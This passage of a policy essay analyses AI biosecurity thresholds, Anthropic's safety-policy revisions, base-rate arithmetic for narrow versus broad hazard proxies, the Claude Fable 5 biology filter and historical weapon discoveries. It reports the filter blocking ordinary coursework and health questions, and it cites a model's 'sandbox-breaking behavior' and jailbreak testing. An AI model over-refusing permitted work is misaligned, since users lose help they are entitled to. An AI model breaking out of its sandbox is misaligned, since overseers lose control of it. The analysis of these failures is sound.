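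Anthropic had made earlier concessions. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. A forum post, *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, criticises the company for dropping a 2023 promise to define the next level of safeguards before reaching ASL-3.

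In February, Anthropic removed the threshold for automating entry-level research, two weeks after saying it was getting harder to rule out that the threshold had been reached. The practical loss was smaller than it looks because Anthropic had separately promised sabotage reports, but Painter warned about this kind of sequence.

Anthropic made a different kind of revision in April 2026, giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

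### Did false alarms cause it?

No published study appears to link changes in AI companies' thresholds to false alarms. Anthropic's February change only partly supports that explanation. If the company had grown tired of repeated false alarms, we would expect it to have relaxed the safeguards they triggered, but it kept them. It dropped its pause commitment, which mattered most for higher thresholds that its models had not crossed and that would have been far more expensive to meet. That choice fits concerns about cost and competition better than fatigue with false alarms.

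The experience of May 2025 still contributed, because the company learned that an alarm might stay unconfirmed for many months. An unconfirmed alarm may be correct, but it can affect people who have to justify an expensive response in much the same way as a false one. Better evidence after each alarm might therefore do more to preserve a threshold than a lower false-alarm rate would.

A proper study would record when companies changed their thresholds, which alarms had gone off before, what investigators later found and how much each response cost. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, so the study would have about a dozen cases at most, and nearly all of these companies face the same competition. Internal records would help more than statistics. Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's reasoning because the accident investigation had made the agency's documents public,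 but AI developers mostly keep theirs private.

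## Do narrower proxies cut false alarms?

Screening only a few fields cuts false alarms sharply if those fields contain much more than their share of the dangerous projects. In the earlier example, a government screened 100,000 research projects, 10 of them dangerous, with a test that flagged 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the rest. Suppose 5,000 of the projects are in hazard-dense fields, such as parts of virology and toxicology, where an unusually large share of the work could contribute to a weapon. If those 5,000 include 8 of the 10 dangerous projects, the government could run the same test on just those 5,000.

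| | All 100,000 projects | Only the 5,000 in hazard-dense fields |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 625 |
| True alarms | 9 | about 7 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | about 250 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.18% | 2.8% |
| Share of all dangerous projects caught | 90% | 72% |

The hazard-dense fields have 80% of the dangerous projects but only 5% of all projects, so dangerous projects are 16 times as common there as in all fields combined. This makes an alarm almost 16 times as likely to be true. Overall detection falls to 72% because the government never tests the two dangerous projects in other fields.

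The government could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold while still screening everything. The next table compares the two approaches at the same number of false alarms, again assuming that scores follow bell curves.

| False alarms | Dangerous projects caught when screening every field | Dangerous projects caught when screening only hazard-dense fields |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
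| 250 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| 1,250 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 1,800 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5,000 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

With 250 false alarms, screening only the fields where dangerous projects are most concentrated catches about 7 dangerous projects, while raising the threshold catches 5 or 6. Narrowing does better because a project's field provides information that its test score doesn't. Above about 1,800 false alarms, screening every field catches more, since the narrower set of fields contains only 8 dangerous projects.

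At the original threshold, screening every field catches 1.8 more dangerous projects on average and raises about 4,750 more false alarms, so it is better only if catching each additional dangerous project is worth more than about 2,600 false alarms.

These figures depend on how concentrated the danger is in the 5,000 projects. If those projects had only a proportional share of it, the percentage of alarms that are true would stay at 0.18% and detection would fall to 4.5%. We can't determine the real concentration from the records of past government screening.

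False alarms may be concentrated in the same hazard-dense fields that a narrower proxy would screen. Harmless virology looks much more like dangerous virology than harmless astronomy does, so a test for weapon-related work may already raise many of its false alarms in fields like virology. If half of the original 5,000 false alarms came from hazard-dense fields, screening only those fields would leave 2,500, and about 0.3% of alarms would be true. Narrowing helps most when the original test doesn't depend on the subject of the work, as with a test of general research skill.

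Narrowing the proxy also lowers the false alarm rate only for people outside the chosen fields. A harmless virology project still has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm.

### Where to draw the line

Narrowing a proxy for AI models requires deciding which abilities count as hazardous. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues base this decision on potential harm. They want evaluators to start with abilities that could help create a pathogen transmissible enough to cause a pandemic in people, or a similar disaster among animals or plants. Toxins get lower priority because, although they can kill many people, they don't spread from one victim to the next.

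Pannu and colleagues advise testing whether a model can help produce a dangerous trait, such as the ability to escape immunity, in any pathogen, rather than building the tests around a list of named pathogens. Such a list is easy to follow, but biologists increasingly work with parts of organisms, so a new construct can have a dangerous trait without belonging to a listed species. A list can also make people less alert to new dangers. Testing for traits is better suited to weapons that nobody has invented yet, although somebody still has to think of the trait.

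The tests are hard to build because checking a design for a more dangerous virus means making the virus, which could cause the accident evaluators want to avoid. They therefore need harmless stand-ins. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, neither the US nor the British government had released standard tests. Generating viral variants that evade immunity was the only one of the paper's example abilities that Pannu and colleagues knew researchers had fully demonstrated.

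Their examples come from US policy on dual-use research, which defines the research it covers by category of experiment. The 2024 version gave top priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, regardless of the starting pathogen. Applying the policy to AI would mean asking whether a model can do on a computer what a listed experiment does in the laboratory.

Governments have already screened projects by research category, and the share that NIH flagged depended heavily on the categories' wording. AI evaluators who borrow these categories will have the same problem unless they attach a measurable score to each one.

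A 2023 US executive order also set a narrower threshold, requiring developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for general models. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Within biology, the rule measured only computing power, so it would have treated a model trained on crop genes the same as one trained on human viruses.

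Another approach judges a skill by the step it helps an attacker complete. In a guide for CSIS, Carter Musheno describes an attacker's resources as rungs on a ladder and adds a gate, which is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A skill counts as dangerous only if it weakens an obstacle on the way to the gate. A tester has to specify the harm, the actor, what the actor already has, which obstacle the model weakens and which remain.

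Musheno describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. A test that measured only whether AI can help design a working virus would raise an alarm regardless of who was using it. But the researchers were experts with specially adapted models, and they had to screen extensively in the laboratory. The same ability would therefore bring a novice little closer to a weapon, though it might help a well-equipped laboratory a good deal.

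Separate tests for each kind of actor could avoid a false alarm about novices without dismissing a true one about laboratories. Raising the alarm only when a model passes a test for every step would reduce false alarms further, but it would miss many dangerous models. If a dangerous model has a 90% chance of passing each of five tests, and the results are independent, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. The rule would also miss a model that helps only with the one step a state laboratory lacks.

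Musheno reports no trial of the whole method, but researchers have tried parts of it. *ABC-Bench* tests individual steps, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues compared novices with and without AI.

Evaluators could look for hazardous skill beyond what a model's general ability predicts. They would plot many models' hazard scores against their general scores, fit a line and raise an alarm about any model well above it. Most models would be near the line, so this alarm wouldn't go off for every capable model.

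Reflection AI's results for Beam and Kimi K3 illustrate the main weakness. Beam matched Kimi K3 on the pathogen-related tests despite lower scores in general biology, so the alarm would flag Beam but not Kimi K3. Judging by these scores, though, an attacker would get about as much help from either model.

Uplift depends on total hazardous skill, including the part that comes with general ability. If every company's models become excellent at everything together, none will be far above the line, but all may be dangerous. Measuring excess hazardous skill seems more useful for detecting models trained specially on hazardous material, or for checking that a developer's data filtering worked. METR's template offers a more direct way to detect such models, because special training on chemical or biological data is enough to trigger its alarm. None of the developer policies discussed so far uses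 excess hazardous skill as an alarm.

### The Claude Fable 5 filter

Anthropic has tried narrowing the filter it applies to users' requests. It had long blocked a small set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it first widened the filter to cover most requests about biology and chemistry. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests in place of Fable 5, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

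Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the company chose the wider filter because it was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one example, Anthropic tested whether models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task.

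Anthropic's 2025 filters followed from a weapon-specific alarm, but in 2026 the company decided to block most of biology partly because of models' skill at ordinary, beneficial biology. The 2026 decision gives much stronger support to critics of broad proxies, who fear that treating scientific skill as a warning will lead to blocked science.

The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that an older model would answer some of their questions. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist objected that the filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and feared that governments might require the same filter for every new model. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that the blocking became a running joke and that some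 users reported sessions stopping mid-task.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic conceded that the filter would raise many false alarms. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it explained that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology. It also argued that misuse could be catastrophic, and that harmful and beneficial work can be hard to tell apart. For example, scientists developing the blood pressure drug captopril had to isolate components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

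In terms of the threshold formula, Anthropic was saying that a miss would do enormous harm and a fallback to Opus 4.8 does little harm. The second claim is reasonable for someone who wants a symptom explained, because Opus 4.8 can do that. It is less convincing for a researcher who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 couldn't do the job.

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards went off in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model as well as biology, and most users probably weren't asking about biology. The rate for biologists could therefore have been close to 100%. If 2% of sessions concerned biology, for example, the filter could have interrupted every one of them and the total could still have been below 5%.

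### Fewer alarms and unknown misses

Anthropic narrowed the filter in August by rewriting the rules that define which content to block, describing harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining the filter on new examples. Ordinary questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5, answered them instead of Fable 5.

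| Date | Biology requests that Anthropic directs to a weaker model | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026, Fable 5 | most requests | all safeguards together go off in under 5% of sessions |
| August, Fable 5 revised | virology, toxicology, molecular design and some harmless requests close to the line | about 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September, Fable 5.1 | life-science research and development | 85% fewer alarms on harmless elementary biology and medical questions than at Fable 5's launch |
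| November, Fable 5.2 | most biology research tasks | about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The 85% cut reported in September is the August improvement, not a further one. In August, Anthropic used the figure for all biology fallbacks across its products, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* uses it only for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

The two descriptions can give quite different results. Suppose 900 of 1,000 fallbacks came from harmless elementary questions and 100 from professional research. If fallbacks from elementary questions fell by 85% and those from professional research stayed the same, 235 would remain, a total reduction of 76.5%. Both descriptions can be accurate only if elementary questions caused nearly all the fallbacks or if fallbacks from professional research fell too.

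The November figure comes from Anthropic's early testing, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If both reductions apply to the same mix of requests, biology blocks have fallen by about 91% since launch (15% × 60% = 9% remaining). This estimate is rough because the two tests may have involved different products and users.

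These reductions are large, even allowing for Anthropic having measured them itself, but they don't measure how many dangerous requests the narrower filter misses. In its August announcement, Anthropic gave no miss rate and said only that it had checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. In November it said the safeguards were as robust as before.

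The number of fallbacks doesn't show how many dangerous requests a filter misses, because so few requests are dangerous. Suppose 10 of a million biology requests are dangerous, and the old filter blocked 950,000 requests, including all 10. After an 85% reduction, the new filter blocks 142,500. The reduction is 85% whether the new filter catches all 10 dangerous requests or only 5.

Anthropic says that it moved the boundary between allowed and blocked requests and that the filter has become better at recognising subtle differences. Moving the boundary alone would probably let through additional dangerous requests along with the harmless ones, while a filter that distinguishes them better could raise fewer false alarms without missing more dangerous requests. The published figures can't show how much each change contributed to the reduction.

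Testers could compare how many dangerous requests the old and new filters miss by sending both the same set. If the new filter blocked all 300 requests in a representative set, the rule of three would put its miss rate for requests of that kind below 1%, with 95% confidence. A determined attacker would try to disguise the requests, so the set would need to include disguised versions.

In June, Anthropic published this kind of evidence for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. An outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known methods of getting around safeguards. A similar summary for biology would let outsiders judge the August change, and it wouldn't have to include the requests.

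The effect of flagging a request also depends on the fallback model. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 for biology, harmless users presumably got better answers after a false alarm, but so would an attacker whose request the filter caught. Anthropic says Opus 5 has less biological capability than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. If that gap closes, false alarms will matter less, but catching a dangerous request will also achieve less.

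### Verified access for scientists

The August revision mainly helped patients, students and health workers. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The remaining false alarms mostly affect scientists in fields where hazards are common, as in the example of the 5,000 projects.

Those scientists may be missing out on a great deal. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, to design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs, which covered 12 targets, and nearly half worked. Anthropic says the typical success rate in the field is 10% to 15%.

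Anthropic's answer is to check the person as well as the request. In June it planned to give a small number of researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September this plan had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Vetted scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, but the cybersecurity restrictions stay in place. By then the programme had enrolled its first participants, but only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for advanced capabilities through the programme.

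Verifying users can reduce false alarms without changing the filter for everyone else. Suppose professional biologists send 100,000 requests that the public filter would block, and 10 of them are dangerous. If vetted users, who bypass that filter, send 60,000 of these requests, including one of the dangerous ones, the filter blocks only the other 40,000. Nine of those are dangerous, so the dangerous share of blocked requests rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,400. The vetted user's dangerous request may get through, unless the verification programme's own safeguards catch it.

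The value of this trade depends on how well the vetting works against the people Anthropic worries about. Requiring proof of employment at a laboratory would exclude most amateurs, but a scientist in a state weapons programme may have an excellent CV and work in a real laboratory. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had authorised access to the bacterium. Restricting the programme to American organisations excludes many foreign state laboratories, but it also excludes harmless scientists who work at those laboratories or at foreign universities.

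Anthropic hasn't announced how many scientists it has accepted or rejected, or how long applicants wait. The wait could matter as much as the accuracy of the vetting, as it did for the Visas Mantis checks. If a scientist waits months for access to Mythos, Anthropic may have already replaced the model.

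## Which dangers would a narrow list of fields miss?

In the example of 100,000 research projects, screening only the hazard-dense fields worked well because those fields contained 8 of the 10 dangerous projects. Defenders of broad proxies can reply that nobody knows what share of future weapons would come from those fields. People decide which fields are hazardous by looking at known weapons, so their list may be least reliable for the unknown weapons that a broad proxy is supposed to warn about.

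We can use past discoveries as a rough check by asking which fields a careful person would have listed shortly before each one, and whether the discovery came from one of those fields.

### Five discoveries

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin who were trying to identify radioactive substances, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. A careful list of weapon-related fields in 1937 would have included explosives, poison gas and aircraft, but probably not radiochemistry. Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, had called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine" in 1933.

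Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, disagreed. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction that same year, applied for a patent in 1934, and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. A list based on majority opinion would have left out nuclear physics, but one that gave some weight to worried specialists might have included it.

Gerhard Schrader discovered the first nerve agent in December 1936 while looking for insecticides for the German company IG Farben. A list of dangerous fields from that time would have started with the gases of the First World War, and might also have covered insecticides because farmers used some of the same gases to kill pests. German law already required companies to report inventions of possible military value, whatever their field, and the army had a sample within months. The government wanted the weapon, but the rule shows that reporting can work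 without a list if the discoverer recognises the danger, as Schrader did when the substance made him ill.

British chemists discovered the V-series, a more potent group of nerve agents, through pesticide research in the early 1950s. By then the Allies had captured the German research, so a careful list would have included this kind of pesticide.

The mousepox experiment of 2001 also came from pest control. Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, in Australia, wanted a virus that would make mice infertile, so they added an immune-system gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed all the unvaccinated mice, even genetically resistant ones, and 60% of the vaccinated mice, according to Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) in *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification using annotated sequences*. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes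 the fear that a similar change might help smallpox escape the vaccine.

A list of dangerous human pathogens would not have covered the mousepox experiment, because it would have included smallpox but not mousepox. The US policy of 2012, written 11 years after the experiment, would not have covered it either. Making a vaccine less effective was one of the effects on the policy's list, but the policy applied only to certain agents, and mousepox wasn't among them. Britain's three largest funders of life sciences check all proposals against the same list of effects, whatever the organism, so their rule would have covered the experiment.

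Even so, a reviewer might not have raised an alarm. Australian authorities had reviewed and approved the experiment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. Jackson and Ramshaw's team called the result "totally unexpected", but critics argued that earlier evidence had "fully predicted" a more harmful virus.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes the most recent case, in which researchers used a commercial AI model for designing medicines to design toxic molecules instead. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including some related to known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them, so the experiment shows that the model could suggest candidates, which is far short of producing a weapon.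 A list of known chemicals would have missed the new molecules, but toxicology would probably have been on a list of fields.

| Discovery | Would a list of known weapons have covered it? | Would a careful list of fields have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1938 | no | probably not |
| First nerve agent, 1936 | no | perhaps |
| V-series, early 1950s | no | yes |
| Mousepox, 2001 | no | yes |
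| Drug-discovery model, 2022 | only in part | yes |

The defenders are therefore right about lists of known agents, but a careful list of fields would have done much better.

A broad proxy probably would not have helped either. If a government in 1938 had measured general research skill by counting productive scientists in well-equipped laboratories, it would have flagged Hahn's institute, the Oxford laboratory that was about to turn penicillin into a medicine, and every other good laboratory in the world. The warning that science could produce a terrible new weapon would have been correct, but it would have given the government no reason to watch radiochemistry more closely than dye chemistry.

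A test of general research skill would have missed the 2022 case because the drug-discovery model, like the biological design tools, could propose molecules but couldn't plan an experiment.

### Choosing cases with hindsight

These five cases probably make lists look worse than they are. People remember them because the danger came from an unexpected field. Nobody cites the hydrogen bomb as a failure of lists, since it came from nuclear weapons research, which any list would have included. To measure how often lists miss dangers, we would need a sample of all dangerous discoveries, including the unsurprising ones.

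Hindsight can also make lists look better than they are. Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been (*Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, 1975). People who were told that one of the outcomes had happened rated it as more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Someone who knows what Schrader found will easily believe that a careful list in 1936 would have included insecticides. The same bias may affect the critics who thought the mousepox result was predictable.

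The cases also leave out surprises that turned out harmless, so we can't learn anything about false alarms from them. Researchers genetically modify organisms and viruses in thousands of experiments each year, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that some unexpected results are only natural. Suppose they do 5,000 such experiments a year and 1% produce a surprise. That makes 1,000 surprises in 20 years. If mousepox was the only worrying one, treating every surprise as a danger would have been wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

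Missing a discovery may not matter much if its field is added to the list soon afterwards. Fission was discovered more than six years before the first nuclear test in July 1945, and American physicists began withholding papers on it in 1940. A government that revised its list every year could have added nuclear physics well before the test. After the mousepox paper, the National Research Council listed experiments that could make a vaccine ineffective among seven kinds needing review, in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). *Dual-use decision making* dates policymakers' awareness of the whole problem to 2001, the year of the mousepox paper and the anthrax letters.

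But this works only if the people who write the list hear about the discovery. Germany kept its nerve agents secret, and the Allies didn't understand what Germany had until 1945, more than eight years after Schrader's discovery.

### When biology stands in for chemistry

Even a listed field can get little attention. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks from AI than to biological ones. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, in the newsletter osint4cbrne, describes how OpenAI combines the two in one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for its thresholds. An opinion piece in TIME argues that the risk of a pandemic virus is "not an adequate proxy" for other threats, because the technical steps differ.

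Suppose 6 of 10 dangerous models could help with biological weapons and the other 4 with chemical weapons. A test with "chemical and biological" in its name that consists mostly of biology questions might catch 90% of the biological cases but only 30% of the chemical ones. It would then catch 66% of the dangerous models.

WMDP includes chemistry questions, and *Mind the Chemical Gap* mentions another test, ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 samples covering the properties of chemicals, their legality and requests to make them. But in *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a chemist who works on AI evaluations doubts that questions about a fixed set of dangerous chemicals are enough. A model that can identify a compound as toxic may be unable to work out why a reaction failed or how to make a larger quantity. The chemist wants tests of those skills and fears that evaluators who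 come mostly from biology will overlook them.

It makes sense to put biology first because a pathogen can spread around the world, while the harm from a chemical is limited by how much of it somebody makes and releases. A commenter on the essay makes this point, and the chemist accepts it. But the records that Gupta and colleagues used contain over four times as many chemical plots as biological ones, so the priority given to biology depends on how bad the worst case could be rather than on how many plots there have been.

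The chemistry gap is weak support for broad proxies, because chemical weapons are a known danger and evaluators can close the gap by writing better chemistry tests. A high general score might still have led evaluators to look at chemistry, since general ability tracked hazardous chemical knowledge quite closely in Ren and colleagues' comparison.

Unlisted chemicals are a harder problem. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, estimates that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

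### How complete does the list have to be?

The next table shows what happens if the listed fields contain more or fewer than 8 of the 10 dangerous projects. Everything else in the example stays the same, so screening every field would still catch 9 of the 10 and raise about 4,750 more false alarms than screening only the listed fields.

| Dangerous projects in the listed fields, of 10 | Caught by screening only those fields | Share of alarms that are true | Extra false alarms for each extra catch if the government screens everything |
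|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.1 | 3.1% | 5,300 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 2.8% | 2,600 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 2.1% | 1,300 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.4% | 880 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.7% | 660 |

The last column shows when the lost coverage outweighs the reduction in false alarms. If catching one dangerous project is worth 2,000 false alarms, the government should screen only the listed fields when they contain 8 of the dangerous projects, but screen everything when they contain only 6.

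We can also compare the two approaches without assigning a value to each dangerous project caught, by setting the thresholds so that both raise the same number of false alarms. At 250 false alarms, screening only the listed fields catches more dangerous projects if those fields contain more than about 6 of the 10. The break-even number is about 5 at 50 false alarms and nearly 8 at 1,250. So a government that can tolerate many false alarms needs a more complete list to justify screening only the listed fields.

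A careful list of fields would have covered three of the five historical discoveries, or four if we count insecticides. That is 6 or 8 out of 10, close to the point where the two approaches are equally good. Five cases remembered for being surprising can't settle the matter, but they suggest that 8 out of 10 isn't absurdly optimistic.

These calculations favor broad screening because they assume the test works equally well outside the listed fields. But a reviewer who read Hahn and Strassmann's plans in 1938 would have had no reason to flag them. If the test catches only 20% of dangerous projects in unlisted fields, screening all projects in the original example catches an average of 0.4 more dangerous ones. Each extra catch comes with about 12,000 false alarms instead of 2,600.

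Experts can have trouble recognising danger even in a listed field. NIH didn't expect EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus experiments to produce viruses more harmful to people. Godbold and colleagues note that some of the resulting viruses were more harmful in animals altered to resemble humans. They also note that DARPA, the US military research agency, turned down a proposal for similar work.

A test of general research skill in AI models avoids this difficulty, since it doesn't require anyone to recognise a weapon.

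### Revising the list

The obvious way to fix an outdated list is to revise it regularly. The OPCW's advisers concluded that no single assessment of AI can remain sufficient and recommend continued monitoring. They also suggest using AI tools to look for dangerous chemicals missing from the Convention's lists.

The Convention shows how slow revision can be. Its lists took effect in 1997, and member states first amended them in 2019 to add the nerve agents known as Novichoks. That was a year after somebody used one in Salisbury, England, and 27 years after the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov publicly revealed the programme behind them. The delay did less harm than it might have because the Convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The lists mainly determine what companies and governments must declare and what inspectors check. AI developers could similarly prohibit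 help with any mass-casualty weapon and use the list of fields only to decide where to test most thoroughly.

Without a rule for adding fields, the list may grow until it covers all of science. One possible rule is to add a field when screening it would catch enough dangerous projects to justify the false alarms. With the test in this example, if catching one dangerous project justifies 1,000 false alarms, a field belongs on the list when more than about 1 in 18,000 of its projects are dangerous. Nobody could have estimated that share for nuclear physics in 1937, but a committee might have concluded from Szilard's warning that it was above 1 in 18,000. Officials can use the same rule to remove fields, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of blame if something goes wrong.

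Another approach is to review surprising results. Physiology News describes a proposal by Malcolm Dando, a specialist in biological weapons control, for four levels of oversight, the last of which would deal with odd and unexpected findings such as the mousepox result. Nobody would have to predict the surprise, but the review would come after the experiment, so it could affect only what the researchers published or did next. In the mousepox case, Australia's government decided that publishing was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger.

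### Random checks outside the list

A government could also review a random sample of the projects that its list leaves out. In the original example, there are 95,000 such projects, and 2 are dangerous. If reviewers examine 1%, or 950 projects, each dangerous project has only a 1% chance of being in the sample. Auditing 25% of the projects, the limit in the 2026 US policy, would raise that chance to 25% but require nearly 24,000 reviews.

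A small sample can't show that the list is complete, either. Even if all 950 reviews find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 320 for the share of unlisted projects that are dangerous, so there could still be nearly 300 dangerous ones.

Random checks are better at detecting projects that are more common than dangerous ones, such as those that could plausibly contribute to a weapon with some further effort. If 1 in 500 unlisted projects fits that description, reviewers who recognise such projects have an 85% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 950. Finding several in the same field would be a good reason to add that field to the list.

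Reviewers can improve their chances of finding a dangerous project by concentrating on fields close to the listed ones, as pesticide research was close to research on war gases. Suppose these nearby fields contain 10,000 of the unlisted projects, including one of the two dangerous ones. If all 950 reviews are of projects in these fields, the chance of picking that dangerous project rises from 1% to 9.5%. The chance of finding the other one falls to zero, so it makes sense to keep a few reviews for the remaining unlisted fields.

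Only about 20 leading AI models appear each year, so evaluators can test them all and sample scientific fields rather than models. Each year they could choose a few unlisted fields at random and ask specialists to work with the newest models for several weeks, alongside someone who knows about weapons. Urbina and colleagues' experiment began in a similar way, after organisers of a conference at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory invited them to consider the security risks of new technology (Hendrix, 2022, *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*). It started as a thought experiment and ended as a working demonstration on a computer, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).
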